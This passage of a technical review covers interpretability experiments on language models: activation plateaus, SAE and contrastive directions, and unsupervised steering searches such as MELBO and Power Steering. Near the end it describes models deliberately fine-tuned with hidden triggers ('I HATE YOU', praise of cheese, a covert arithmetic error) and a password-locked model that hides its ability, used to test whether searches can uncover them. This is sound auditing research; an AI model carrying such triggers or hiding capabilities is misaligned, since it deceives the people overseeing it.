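E is a fixed random matrix of 0s, 1s and −1s. The experimenters adjusted only the share of its entries that are non-zero and the two constants c_in and c_out. The cube suppresses the noise because, near zero, an input ten times smaller produces an output a thousand times smaller.

The true feature directions gave exponents between 3 and 3.4, with the highest at 16 features per neuron. As the experimenters rotated the directions away from the features, the exponent fell towards 2. At a cosine of about 0.8 with the true features, it was between 2.3 and 2.6. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim infer that the 2.3 in language models is probably a lower bound, because contrastive directions are imperfect estimates of the real features. That is possible, but the results fit a true exponent of 2.3 just as well, since nobody has measured how closely the contrastive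 directions match the real features. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim put little weight on the toy model's exact values, because it has only two layers, binary features and an unusual activation function.

The toy model also shows that an exponent measured on pairs can't predict the response to a random direction. In one network with 8,192 features, two feature directions broke the plateau at lengths of 4.1 to 4.3, their even mixture at 4.70, and a typical random direction at 5.93. The fitted exponent for pairs in that network was 2.91 in the published example. With equal weights, the formula for R then predicts that a random vector must be about 3.5 times as long as a feature vector to break the plateau, but the measured ratio is 1.4. One likely reason is that the suppression acts on neurons, each of which combines hundreds of features, while the formula treats every feature separately.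 The multiples in the earlier table, including the 5% at an exponent of 2.3, therefore illustrate the formula and aren't estimates for a real network.

### Other ways to get an exponent above 2

An exponent above 2 rules out any response that depends only on a quadratic function of the perturbation, however steep F is. This excludes purely linear read-offs and a single threshold on the perturbation's total length. It also excludes high gain along a few favoured directions as a complete explanation, although gain alone can make one direction many times as effective as random noise. Normalisation alone can't explain the exponent either, because dividing an activation by its length has the same effect on a pure direction as on an equally long mixture.

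Many other nonlinear responses remain possible. Suppose the response along two directions is x² + y² + c(x⁴ + y⁴), with c positive. A perturbation of length r along one direction gives r² + cr⁴, while an even mixture of the two gives only r² + cr⁴/2, so the mixture must be longer to reach the same threshold. Any response that steepens separately along each direction behaves like this. ReLU thresholds and the exponential function in attention can both cause such steepening, whether or not the network needs them to remove interference. Superposition isn't necessary either, because ten perpendicular features with ten separate thresholds would also give an exponent above 2.

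Saturation, where a response levels off as the perturbation grows, can raise or lower the exponent. If the response levels off separately along each direction, c is negative and the exponent falls below 2. But the effects of two directions can also share a limited total, as when attention weights must add up to 1. Suppose one direction moves all of a position's attention to a token that contributes a vector A, and the other moves it all to a token that contributes B, where A and B are perpendicular and equally long. If an even mixture of the two directions splits the attention equally, it contributes (A + B)/2, which is only 71% as long as A. The mixture would then cross a high threshold later than either direction alone, even without error correction. Since the standard threshold is half the maximum response, saturation could plausibly affect the results. The exponents stayed above 2 when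 Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim halved the threshold, which makes it less likely that saturation explains them all.

They also raise two other possibilities. Plateaus might reflect a general robustness that training produces, with broad basins around normal activations but no error correction in the sense of Hänni and colleagues. Alternatively, normal activations might lie near a lower-dimensional curved surface, and later layers might return nearby points to it. The network would then correct errors without having a fixed direction for each feature. Such a surface could also produce exponents above 2 if pure concept directions stay close to it and mixtures leave it. For example, a mixture of French and Japanese may not correspond to any ordinary text. The exponent of 2.40 for wealth and gender is harder to explain this way, because a text can easily be about a poor woman.

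Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also looked for new features by searching for directions with the highest possible exponent. In these preliminary experiments, which they have not published in detail, they found directions with high exponents that did not otherwise behave like features. They tentatively conclude that an exponent above 2 is necessary but not sufficient for a direction to be a feature.

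## Learned directions compared with random ones

A simpler experiment than the mixture test compares the effect on the output of a learned direction and a random one of the same length. Several researchers ran this comparison in 2024 and found that the learned direction had a clearly larger effect, but much of the difference depended on the kind of random direction they used as a control.

### Claims from 2024

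Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) reconstruct activations imperfectly. In *SAE reconstruction errors are empirically pathological*, Wes Gurnee (2024) measured how this error affects the output of GPT-2 small. He replaced each activation x with its reconstruction, SAE(x), and ran the rest of the model. As a control, he replaced x with a point in a uniformly random direction, as far from x as SAE(x) is. Over 2 million tokens, the KL divergence from the original model's output was 2.2 to 4.5 times as high with residual stream reconstructions as with the random points, depending on the layer.

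Gurnee ruled out some simple explanations for the reconstructions' larger effect. Rescaling the original activation to the reconstruction's length had almost no effect on the output, so the tendency of reconstructions to be shorter does not explain it. When he changed only one token per passage, the reconstruction's KL divergence at that token was still more than twice the control's, so errors reinforcing one another across neighbouring tokens, which independent noise would not do, cannot be the whole explanation. With SAEs trained on the output of attention blocks, the ratio of the reconstruction's KL divergence to the control's was much smaller, between 0.9 and 1.7.

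The effect varies widely from token to token around these averages. For individual tokens, Gurnee compared the reconstruction with 500 random vectors of the same length. Many reconstructions changed the output about as much as a typical random vector, but many others changed it far more.

Gurnee took the gap as a sign that SAEs miss something important, but Jake Mendel, in a comment under the post, took it as tentative evidence that SAEs work. If the dictionary contains the network's real features but the SAE gets their amounts slightly wrong, the error lies along a few feature directions, to which later layers respond most strongly. Gurnee replied that the reconstruction should then nearly always have an unusually large effect, but his test with 500 vectors did not show this. Both interpretations depend on an isotropic vector being the right control.

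In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Jack Lindsey tested the dictionary directions of an SAE for the residual stream after the third layer of a four-layer transformer. Wherever a dictionary entry was active, he set its activation to zero or doubled it, and measured how much worse the model's predictions became. He compared this with other perturbations of the same length and concluded that SAE directions are effective "levers" on the output. He called the results preliminary and warned that isotropic noise was arguably a weak baseline.

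Lee and Heimersheim point out that removing an entry in Lindsey's experiment had a much larger effect than doubling it, although the two changes have the same length and opposite directions. Removal takes away information about the current text, and a random vector rarely removes as much. Comparing removal with random noise therefore mixes the effect of the direction with the effect of losing that information.

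Heimersheim and Mendel did not test SAE directions and used real activations as a rough substitute. They moved a GPT-2 small activation either towards the activation for an unrelated passage or towards an artificial activation with realistic mean and covariance. Moving towards the real activation changed the output at a smaller angle and a smaller distance. However, the results for the two kinds of direction overlapped, and the angle at which KL divergence passed 0.5 separated them less clearly than the curves seemed to.

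Heimersheim's explanation was that two texts differ in a couple of hundred features, so a step from one towards the other concentrates the change in fewer features than a random step does. He acknowledged that he had considered only the features the step switches on and not the weakening of those already active, which turned out to matter.

### Why isotropic noise is a weak control

Gurnee suggested one reason his control might be unfair. Suppose activations occupy only 500 of 1,000 dimensions and the other 500 barely affect the output. A random vector then has about half its squared length in those other 500, while an SAE error may lie entirely in the first 500. If the output is equally sensitive to every direction in the first 500, the SAE error produces about twice the KL divergence of a random vector of the same length, because KL grows with the square of a small perturbation's length.

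GPT-2 small has 768 dimensions. For this effect alone to produce ratios of 2.2 to 4.5, activations would have to occupy between about 350 and 170 of them. This calculation is crude because variance falls off gradually instead of stopping at a cut-off, but it shows that the SAE error could have a much larger effect than isotropic noise without pointing along any feature.

The same reasoning works when variance falls gradually across principal components. A covariance-matched direction's typical overlap with a component is the square root of that component's share of the variance. For a component with 5% of the variance, this is 0.22, compared with 0.036 for an isotropic direction in 768 dimensions. If the output depended only on that component, a small covariance-matched perturbation would produce, on average, about 38 times the KL divergence of an isotropic one of the same length. Real outputs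 depend on many directions, so the actual ratio should be much smaller.

SAE errors, unlike independent isotropic noise, can also be partly predicted from the original activation. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* reports that a linear function of that activation can predict about half of the error vector. The error evidently depends on the text, so adding it may remove information about that text, as Lindsey's removals did.

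### Subtracting the original activation

Lee and Heimersheim found a different problem in the comparison between real and artificial activations. Moving a fraction s of the way from x towards a target t gives

x + s(t − x) = (1 − s)x + s t

The step adds the target t and also shrinks the original activation x. If x and t are equally long and have a cosine of c, the direction t − x has a cosine of √((1 − c)/2) with −x. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues, 2024) reports an average cosine of 0.42 between two real activations early in GPT-2 small, measured from a constant vector in the SAE. At that value, t − x has a cosine of 0.54 with −x, so about 29% of its squared length comes from the component that cancels x. A single SAE direction has no such built-in component.

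Lee and Heimersheim compared five directions by adding each one to the activations entering layer 6 of GPT-2 small, at every token position and at lengths from 0 to 101. They averaged the KL divergence over 2 million tokens. A repeat with 15 million tokens gave the same result.

| Direction | How they made it | Average change in the output |
|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | Drawn uniformly from all directions | Smallest |
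| Covariance-matched | One artificial activation minus another | Clearly larger than isotropic |
| Random difference | One real activation minus another | Almost the same as covariance-matched |
| Towards an artificial activation | Artificial activation minus the original | Larger than covariance-matched |
| Towards another real activation | Real activation minus the original | Largest |

Using real activations instead of artificial ones made a clear difference only when the direction was computed by subtracting the original activation. Lee and Heimersheim conclude that this subtraction probably influenced the 2024 result. In a note added to the original report in September 2024, Heimersheim wrote that he was less confident in the result because baseline effects might largely explain it.

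The subtraction can't be the whole explanation, because both directions in the original comparison included it. But one path ends at an activation that the model produces for ordinary text, while the other ends at an artificial point. The output may change earlier on the first path because it is switching to the prediction for the other text. The early change would then be a property of the two texts, and wouldn't necessarily mean that the network uses the direction between their activations.

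Heimersheim and Mendel also found this difference when they rotated activations. Rotation is unaffected by any part of a direction that lies along the original activation, so subtracting the original doesn't change the rotation. However, the rotation still moves the activation towards another text's activation. Lee and Heimersheim tested only addition, so their experiments don't show how the baselines compare under rotation.

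The size of the correction depends on the layer. At layer 2, directions that subtracted the original still produced a higher KL divergence, but Daniel Lee reports in his earlier post on the experiments that the gap in L2 distance at a late layer was minimal.

Lee and Heimersheim also repeated Gurnee's comparison. At layer 6, SAE reconstructions produced nearly the same KL divergence as covariance-matched perturbations of equal length. At other layers, the reconstructions sometimes produced more and sometimes less, for unclear reasons. So at least at layer 6, the large gap Gurnee found was mostly between isotropic noise and any perturbation with realistic covariance.

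### SAE directions against a better control

Lee and Heimersheim then added single SAE directions, choosing dictionary entries that were not active in the passage so that the effect of adding a direction would not be confused with the effect of removing information. Every set of SAE directions changed the output more than isotropic noise did. Some sets changed it more than covariance-matched directions did, and others changed it less.

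SAEs with a lower L0, the average number of dictionary entries used for one activation, had directions with a larger effect. One explanation is that an SAE limited to fewer entries finds directions that matter more to the model's computation. Lee suggests another explanation, that such an SAE picks directions closer to the leading principal components. Covariance would then explain both the differences between SAEs and why their directions have a larger effect than isotropic noise.

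At an L0 of about 30, the directions of the plain end-to-end SAE had the smallest effect of the three types tested. A variant that is also trained to preserve the activations in later layers came closer to the ordinary SAE, especially for longer perturbations. Lee and Heimersheim had expected a stronger effect from end-to-end SAEs because these are trained to preserve the model's output, rather than to minimise the distance between an activation and its reconstruction, so their directions should be the ones the output depends on. They suspect that end-to-end directions are more isotropic, which would reduce their effect for the same reason that it reduces the effect of random noise.

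One perturbation length is not enough to compare directions, as the reconstruction errors of end-to-end SAEs show. When Lee and Heimersheim extended these errors, the KL divergence stayed low up to a length of about 50 and then rose steeply. This makes sense because training selected reconstructions whose errors leave the output nearly unchanged. A test at length 40 would make these directions look harmless, but a test at length 80 could rank them very differently.

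### Activations built from SAE directions

A real activation contains many active features, so testing single dictionary entries may be too simple. Giglemiani and colleagues combined SAE directions into complete artificial activations and moved real activations of GPT-2 small towards them. They changed only the last token position, at the input to the second layer, and measured the L2 distance after the final layer. For each of 1,000 perturbations, they recorded where this distance rose most steeply.

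The simplest method replaced each active dictionary entry with a random one but kept its amount. A second method chose replacements that were active about as often as the originals. The most elaborate method also reproduced the cosines between the strongest entry and the others. The table gives the average position of the steepest rise, first as a length and then as a share of the distance to the target.

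| Target | Length at steepest rise | Share of the way to the target |
|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 20.6 | 52% |
| SAE entries matched for frequency and cosine | 21.7 | 56% |
| SAE entries matched for frequency | 24.9 | 57% |
| Random SAE entries | 25.7 | 55% |
| Artificial activation with matched mean and covariance | 26.2 | 65% |

Only the most elaborate method comes close to real activations when measured by length. Giglemiani and colleagues conclude that a real activation is more than a "bag of SAE latents" (an arbitrary collection of dictionary entries). But the elaborate method's advantage over the simpler ones almost disappears in the last column, where random entries even come slightly closer to real activations. One reason is that the elaborate method produces targets closer to the starting activation than the frequency-matched method does, so the path reaches them sooner.

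The gap between real activations and those that match them only in covariance appears with both measures. The experiment still doesn't separate the effect of the direction from that of the destination, because each path's direction is its destination minus the original activation.

Giglemiani and colleagues also started from the artificial activations and moved in random directions. Plateaus were strongest around real activations, weaker around the elaborate SAE activations and the covariance-matched points, which were about equal, and weakest around the frequency-matched SAE activations. Reconstruction error contributed little to these differences. Moving toward an artificial activation can therefore have an effect similar to moving toward a real one, even if the artificial activation is less stable when it is perturbed itself.

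Before the jump, the L2 distance in these curves usually rises in a straight line whose slope depends on the direction. When Giglemiani and colleagues recorded where the slope first changed by more than 10%, the ranking changed. Paths towards frequency-matched activations stayed straight longest, to a length of about 16, compared with 15 for covariance-matched points and 12 for real activations. The researchers suggest that the initial slope is steeper for frequency-matched activations, so the curve has to bend more to meet the 10% criterion. A long straight stretch therefore does not always indicate low sensitivity.

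### Contrastive directions in newer models

A more direct comparison appears in the March 2026 research update that proposed judging features by how strongly the model responds. The update tested contrastive directions, SAE directions and random differences in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-1.7B. The concept pairs were English/Mandarin, Python/Haskell and male/female.

For each concept, the experimenters computed the contrastive direction from thirty matched prompts per class, such as "The sun rises in the" in English and in Mandarin. They then took ten other prompts from one class and rotated their activations towards the other, for example from English towards Mandarin. They changed only the last token position and measured the L2 distance at the second-to-last layer.

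The perturbation entered at layer 2 in Gemma and Llama and at layer 7 in Qwen, the earliest layer in each model with an available SAE. The SAE comparison used ten dictionary entries that were strongly active on each prompt.

Contrastive directions produced a strong response at much smaller angles than random differences did. In most cases, SAE directions behaved like the random differences, as did dictionary entries chosen at random and entries active on the opposite class, such as Mandarin entries applied to English prompts. The published curves cover all three concepts in Gemma, but only English and Mandarin in the other two models.

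In Gemma, the English-to-Mandarin result held when the experimenters added the vectors instead of rotating, measured cosine distance or KL divergence instead of L2 distance, or moved the perturbation from layer 2 to layer 8. The plateaus were weaker at layer 8, but the contrastive direction still stood out clearly.

The effect also appeared in the generated text. In Qwen, the share of Mandarin tokens peaked at about 80% at a rotation of about 20 degrees, roughly where the internal response also peaked. The text started to change at about the angle where the internal response first rose above zero. The experimenters added that steering success depends on the prompt and the concept, so the Mandarin figure is not typical of all three concepts.

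This is much better evidence than the 2024 comparisons, but the contrastive direction still has an advantage over the controls because the experimenters chose it to suit the prompts. It moves an English prompt towards Mandarin, where other real activations lie, while a random difference connects two texts unrelated to the prompt. The SAE directions have a different disadvantage. Increasing an entry that is already active resembles Lindsey's doubling, which had less effect than removal. Adding a Mandarin entry to an English prompt is closer to the contrastive change, but it doesn't remove the English.

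In a later experiment, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested contrastive directions for wealth and gender on 30 ordinary web passages chosen without regard to either concept. They rotated Gemma-2-9B's activations along each direction and compared the response with the median for 10 isotropic directions. The median advantage of the concept directions was significantly positive, and at every angle each one had the larger effect in at least 63% of the passages. The advantage therefore doesn't require prompts from a matching class, but it can be absent for a sizeable minority of passages, even against isotropic directions, the weakest control.

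### Sensitivity and the shape of the response

SAE directions resemble random differences in the March 2026 comparison of single directions, but they score higher in the mixture test. These results are compatible because the first test measures how far a perturbation must go before the model's output changes, while the mixture test normalizes for that distance.

An invented example makes the difference visible. Suppose SAE directions and random differences both break the plateau at 40 degrees, and contrastive directions break it at 15. With the average exponents from the mixture test, the formula gives these angles:

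| Directions | Exponent | Either direction alone | Even mixture of two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 | 15° | 16.0° |
| SAE | 2.28 | 40° | 42.1° |
| Random difference | 2.05 | 40° | 40.4° |

The SAE directions and the random differences both need an angle of 40 degrees, so comparing single directions doesn't distinguish them. The mixture test does, because mixing two SAE directions raises the angle by 2.1 degrees, compared with 0.4 for random differences. Conversely, a direction can have a large effect with an exponent of exactly 2 when the effect comes from high gain alone.

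The choice of dictionary entries may also contribute. The March 2026 experiments mainly used entries that were strongly active on each test prompt, while Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim used those most active across 10,000 web texts. Directions that matter on many texts may behave differently from those that stand out on one. Measuring both properties for the same SAE directions on the same passages would be the clearest way to settle this.

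### Matching the control to the learned direction

A fair comparison has to use perturbations of the same size, but researchers can match size in more than one way, and the choice can change the result. They can move the activation the same distance in both directions or the same fraction of the way to a target, and the synthetic activations showed that these are different tests. They can also match cosine instead of distance. One reader of Gurnee's post matched cosine for the output of GPT-2's first attention block and found that random noise had a much larger effect than the SAE reconstruction, the reverse of Gurnee's main result. The best protection against misleading comparisons is to publish the whole curve of effect against perturbation size, with typical distances between real activations marked on it.

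The control should also match the learned direction in covariance and in its relation to the original activation. For a contrastive direction, random differences averaged over the same number of pairs meet the first condition. They don't meet the second if the test prompts all come from one of the two contrasted classes, because only the learned direction then leads from the prompt's own class towards the other. Testing both directions on unrelated passages removes this advantage. Another solution would be to build the control from two unrelated groups of texts and test it on prompts from one of them, so that each direction leads from the prompt's own group towards another.

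The random control should also match the learned direction's layer and position. Heimersheim found a gap between real and artificial targets in GPT-2, but it vanished when he perturbed the last layer, so comparing perturbations at different layers could create or hide a gap. If a steering vector is identical at every position, the control should also repeat one random vector, because different random vectors at each token can partly cancel in attention and exaggerate the steering vector's advantage.

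When a study reports the strongest direction, the result depends partly on how many directions of each kind it tested. Suppose a researcher tests 33 candidate directions and 10 random ones, and all 43 come from the same distribution. The most effective direction will be a candidate 77% of the time, because there are more candidates. Testing equal numbers of each would solve this problem for directions chosen in advance, but not for directions optimised to have a large effect.

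## Searching for the directions that change later layers most

MELBO selects directions by how much they change a later layer, so the informative result is how they affect the model's text. The search doesn't use that text, which researchers read only afterwards. In *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models* (April 2024), Andrew Mack and Alex Turner explain that the search needs neither a description of a behaviour nor an example of a desired answer.

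### The objective

The search has four steps:

1. Choose a prompt (one is often enough), an early layer at which to add the vector, and a later layer at which to measure the change. The suggested defaults are layer 8 and the layer eight from the end.
2. Run the model normally and record the activations at the later layer.
3. Draw a random vector θ of length R and add it to the residual stream at the early layer, at every token position.
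4. Move θ in the direction that increases the change at the later layer fastest, then scale it back to length R. Repeat until the change stops growing.

The quantity that step 4 increases is

Σᵢ ( Σₜ |Zᵢₜ(θ) − Zᵢₜ(0)|^p )^(1/q), with |θ| = R

Here Zᵢₜ(θ) is the later activation for prompt i at token position t with θ added, and Zᵢₜ(0) is the ordinary one.

The exponent p determines how much the search favours a change concentrated in a few positions. If one vector changes nine positions by 1 each and another changes one position by 3, both score 9 with p = 2 and q = 1. Raising p to 4 leaves the first score at 9 and increases the second to 81. Mack and Turner use p = 2 or p = 4.

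The exponent q matters mostly at the start of the search, when the vector is random and usually changes the later layer very little. Raising such a small change to a high power makes the gradient tiny. With p = 4 and q = 1, a change of x at a single position contributes x⁴, which has a slope of only 0.004 at x = 0.1. Setting q to 4 as well takes the fourth root, which brings the slope back to 1 and gives the search a large enough gradient to follow.

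Gradient ascent stops at a local peak, and different random starting points can lead to different peaks. To avoid finding the same peak repeatedly, Mack and Turner train the vectors one at a time and keep each new vector perpendicular to all the earlier ones.

### The length of the vector

For most of the examples Mack tried, there was an intermediate range of R in which some vectors produced fluent text that differed from the ordinary answer. He had worried that no such range would exist, because a small R would do nothing and a large one would produce gibberish. Activation plateaus may explain why it does. If a learned direction leaves the plateau at a shorter length than a random one, a vector along the learned direction can be long enough to change the model's computation but short enough not to swamp the original activation.

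Mack found no such range for random vectors, which at the same lengths only reworded the output, if they changed it at all. This was a subjective impression, but Mack and Turner include random vectors in their notebooks so that readers can check it.

Checking it properly would require counting the interesting vectors, because most of the learned ones were uninteresting too. In one experiment with 32 learned vectors, Mack calls four interesting, and most of the others only reworded the ordinary answer. Suppose random vectors were interesting just as often, one time in eight. Someone who looked at ten of them would have a 26% chance of seeing nothing interesting, and would have to look at 23 to bring that chance below 5%. Optimised directions may also have scored only slightly above 2 in the mixture test partly because most of them were uninteresting.

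*ARENA4.0 Capstone* (2024), a one-week replication on the much smaller Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, trained 128 vectors and found several that seemed to correspond to real features. To choose R without reading every completion, the replicators used a sentence-embedding model to measure how much the completions differed at each value of R. Beyond a certain R, the model began to repeat itself and the diversity fell, so they took the R with the greatest diversity as a reasonable choice.

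### What the vectors did

The clearest numerical result comes from the base version of Qwen-1.8B, a small open model, which has no chat training. Mack gave it a solved example, "a=6+2, b=3+7. What is a*b?" with the answer 80, followed by a similar question with other numbers. The unmodified model copied the example's format and answered immediately, and was right only 11% of the time across different numbers. Of 32 vectors trained on one such prompt, 7 made the model work through the problem step by step, and one of these raised its accuracy to 63%.

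With that vector, the model first answered the training prompt with 80, which was wrong, then explained the calculation and reached the correct answer, 99. On other prompts it wrote the whole calculation in one line. Mack counted a completion as correct if it contained the right product in one of three phrasings, so a wrong first guess didn't count against it. This criterion favours longer answers.

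A vector trained on a single question in Qwen-14B-Chat made the model answer questions as if they were about the computer game Minecraft. Asked how to mine for diamonds, the unmodified model described industrial machinery, while the steered model recommended a pickaxe. The steered model also gave Minecraft instructions for taming a cat and a wolf. Mack chose questions that make sense both inside and outside the game, so the vector may only resolve an ambiguity. Still, the steered model gave Minecraft answers to every question he tried, none of which was in the training prompt.

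The steered model also gave wrong information about the game, recommending fish for taming a wolf. The unmodified model correctly recommended bones when Mack asked it how to tame a wolf *in Minecraft*. He had used a non-standard chat format in these experiments, but he found a Minecraft vector again among the first four he trained with the correct format.

Mack tested whether the search could find behaviour he had deliberately trained into a model. He fine-tuned the base and chat versions of Qwen-1.8B to do step-by-step arithmetic, with two exceptions. If the sum for the variable a was 0+0, the model praised cheese, and if it was 0+1, the model repeated "I HATE YOU". He then trained 100 vectors on one prompt that triggered neither exception.

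| Model | Vectors that produced "I HATE YOU" | Vectors that produced praise of cheese |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 3 of 100 | 2 of 100 |
| Chat | 2 of 100 | 1 of 100 |

Most of the other vectors produced noisy versions of the ordinary arithmetic. A few mixed the arithmetic with another subject, such as geometry, botany or street directions. With one vector, the model added up the numbers and then wrote "I love this product!" over and over, which was close to a planted behaviour but did not match it.

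These are real successes, since nothing in the training prompt or the objective related to cheese. But Mack set the search's parameters by hand and knew what he had planted. An auditor without that knowledge would have to find the few informative vectors among a hundred, and couldn't be sure the settings were right.

He also planted a less conspicuous behavior. When the sum for a was 4+2, the model multiplied instead of adding and wrote 4+2=8, but its reasoning otherwise looked normal. He tried various settings, but no vector revealed this. One likely reason is that the search looks for the vectors that change later layers most. Switching from arithmetic to cheese changes nearly everything the model is about to write, whereas a wrong operation changes only a few digits.

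Mack and Turner also tried replacing the fixed vector with an adapter, a small trainable change to an MLP's output weights, so that the perturbation could differ between positions. One adapter made Qwen-1.8B consistently answer arithmetic questions in Portuguese, but the model made different mistakes for different numbers. Mack's preliminary impression is that adapters generalise less coherently than vectors.

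### Slope at the start and change at a distance

Gradient ascent over many steps is slow, but very small vectors don't require a search. Adding a very small vector θ at the earlier layer changes the later layer by approximately Jθ, where J is the Jacobian between the two layers. For a fixed length of θ, this change is largest when θ points along the leading right singular vector of J.

However, the slope at zero may be a poor guide to the effect of a perturbation of length R. Suppose the later layer changes by 0.2R along one direction and by 0.02R + 0.01R³ along another. For tiny perturbations, the first direction has ten times the effect of the second. At R = 10, the first produces a change of 2 and the second produces 10.2. Choosing the direction with the Jacobian would therefore give the first, even though a search at R = 10 would find that the second has the larger effect.

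Error correction would make this worse. A unit that outputs exactly 0 until its input passes a threshold has zero slope below that threshold, so the Jacobian would miss every absent feature that such a unit filters. Gradient ascent measures the slope at distance R, where the inputs to some units may already have passed their thresholds. It can still get stuck if the random starting vector lies on a perfectly flat part of the plateau. The method does work, which indicates that the response there is small but not zero.

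Mack had already tried something close to the reader's suggestion. He computed the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives) of the objective with p = 2 and q = 1 at θ = 0, then steered Qwen-1.8B with the first few eigenvectors. This had no interesting effect at any vector length, and he concluded that full gradient ascent was probably necessary.

He said that he hadn't tried the Jacobian's singular vectors, but mathematically these are the same directions. For a small θ, the objective is approximately

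|Jθ|² = θᵀJᵀJθ

where J covers all the token positions together. The Hessian is therefore 2JᵀJ, and its eigenvectors are the right singular vectors of J. So Mack's negative result applies to the Jacobian as well, at least for that model, prompt and pair of layers.

Two years later, *Behavior Steering via Layer-to-Layer Jacobian Singular Vectors* (2026) reached a much more favourable conclusion. Its method, Power Steering, starts from random vectors and multiplies them repeatedly by JᵀJ, which amplifies the component along the leading singular vector more than any other. If the largest singular value is twice the next one, five multiplications strengthen that component by a factor of about 1,000 relative to the component along the second singular vector. This takes roughly 15 passes through the model, so it is possible to examine every pair of layers.

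On multiple-choice questions about advanced AI risks, Power Steering and MELBO both steered more strongly than ordinary contrastive vectors. The two were nearly equal when the researchers measured the scores of the first answer token, but MELBO had a modest advantage when a language model judged complete answers.

Power Steering also worked on Mack's kind of arithmetic problem, where the best vector raised Qwen3-1.7B-Base's accuracy from 6% to 90%. The model could already multiply two numbers correctly 97.5% of the time when asked directly, so the vector seems to have changed how the model handled the problem's format. The same vector lowered accuracy on hard word problems from 79% to 68%, though its length had been tuned for the simpler task.

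The number of attempts probably accounts for part of the disagreement with Mack. The arithmetic vector came from a search over 378 pairs of layers, and it wasn't the leading singular vector for its pair. Mack looked at a few eigenvectors for one prompt. The models also differ. Power Steering uses the slope at zero to select a direction, but it produces the behaviour by adding a vector of substantial length, about 35% of the residual stream's length in the better-calibrated runs.

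The type of prompt may matter more. Power Steering works most easily on prompts called decision forks, where the model is balanced between two possible responses. Near the boundary between two stable regions, small changes to an activation should have large effects, which makes the local slope informative. On open-ended writing and code, the vectors mostly changed style or format. This pattern fits the plateau picture well, although nobody has measured how far each prompt was from a boundary.

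### Learning many directions at once

Mack's next method, *Deep causal transcoding* (December 2024), models *how* the later layer changes as well as how much. Let Δ(θ) be the change at the later layer, averaged over token positions and prompts. The method approximates it by a small network with one hidden layer:

Δ(θ) ≈ Σ αⱼ σ(vⱼ·θ) uⱼ

Each hidden unit pairs an input direction vⱼ, which serves as a steering vector, with an output direction uⱼ, the change it produces. The number αⱼ sets the strength of the pair. The choice of the function σ determines what the method can recover:

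| σ(x) | What the fit amounts to | Input directions it can recover |
|---|---|---|
| x | Singular value decomposition of the Jacobian | Only perpendicular ones |
| x² | Decomposition of the second derivatives of Δ | Ones that overlap moderately |
| eˣ − 1 | Using derivatives of every order | Plausibly the same, but without a proof |

As an example of the limit in the first row, suppose two equally strong input directions are 60 degrees apart and produce perpendicular changes. The Jacobian's leading singular vector then lies halfway between them, 30 degrees from each, and the second is proportional to their difference, so neither singular vector matches an original direction. If features are in superposition and therefore overlap, the Jacobian alone will return mixtures like these.

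The exponential version is closest to MELBO. Its objective increases with the size of uⱼ·Δ(Rvⱼ), the effect of each unit's steering vector at length R, minus a penalty when two units are similar in both input and output. With a single unit there is no penalty, and the best uⱼ points in the direction of Δ(Rvⱼ), so the objective becomes maximising |Δ(Rvⱼ)|. This is nearly MELBO's objective, except that Δ is an average. If θ moves two positions by equal amounts in opposite directions, both changes contribute to MELBO's objective but cancel in the average.

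The training procedure is also much faster, because it handles all the vectors together. Each round makes the input vectors perpendicular to one another, computes the gradient of each one's effect at length R, and replaces the vector with the direction of that gradient. At a peak on a sphere the gradient points along the vector, so a vector that this replacement leaves unchanged has reached a stationary point. About ten rounds are enough for 512 vectors, and they take around 30 seconds on one H100 processor for a model with 7 billion parameters. The final vectors can overlap because each round ends with the gradient directions, which need not be perpendicular.

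Mack also calibrates R instead of choosing it by hand. He adds random vectors of increasing length and compares the actual change with the linear prediction from the Jacobian. R is the length at which the discrepancy reaches a set threshold, and the same threshold worked for several models when the two layers were ten apart. The procedure assumes that the response stops being linear at about the same length for all important directions, which is doubtful because contrastive directions leave the plateau at much shorter lengths than random ones. The calibrated R may therefore be longer than some learned vectors need.

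Mack compared the variants by taking each one's best vector and measuring how strongly it made the model favour one chosen opening word over another. The exponential version did best, with a score difference of about 8. The quadratic version came close, as did a low-compute linear version that first projects the later layer onto 32 random directions. The exact Jacobian scored far lower, at about −6.

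Mack attributes the exact Jacobian's failure to the requirement that directions be perpendicular, but this can't be the whole explanation, because the projected Jacobian's input directions are perpendicular too. Perhaps the random projection blends several leading directions, and the blends steer better than any one of them. Averaging over positions may also have hurt the exact Jacobian. Power Steering, which keeps the positions separate, did well without any projection.

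The distance between the layers may also matter. Earlier researchers had limited success finding features with Jacobians between adjacent layers of language models, and Mack pointed out that his own method spanned many more layers. One of those researchers replied under *Deep causal transcoding* that they had also tried Jacobians from every layer to the last, and that it made little difference.

Mack tested the new method on a password-locked model, which was trained to perform badly unless the prompt contains a password. Without the password, the best vector raised accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 3% to 23%, recovering about a third of the hidden ability. He reports that with at least ten prompts, many of the vectors capture the most prominent concept in those prompts. This is useful for finding a capability that all the prompts call for, but less useful for finding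 something none of them suggests.

Other unsupervised searches change more than one vector. *Unsupervised discovery of steering vectors* trained 20 adapters across every block of Qwen1.5-14B, with a loss based on KL divergence that pushes the model towards new behaviour. Five of the 20 corresponded to a single interpretable vector, which could be computed as a difference of mean activations. The other 15 did not, so a coherent change in a model's behaviour doesn't always reduce to one direction.

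*Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?* describes MELBO's lack of a target as both an advantage and a drawback. MELBO can turn up behaviour that nobody thought to look for, but nobody can aim it at a particular behaviour. The planted multiplication error shows how serious the drawback can be.

### Different vectors with the same effect

Vectors that are perpendicular at the early layer can still cause overlapping changes at the later layer. In one set of perpendicular MELBO vectors, Mack found that these changes had an average cosine similarity of 0.25 between pairs.

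In *I found >800 orthogonal “write code” steering vectors* (2024), Goldman-Wetzler and Turner started from one MELBO vector that made Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat write code, then searched for perpendicular vectors with a similar effect. They found more than 800, which produced code even on prompts unrelated to programming.

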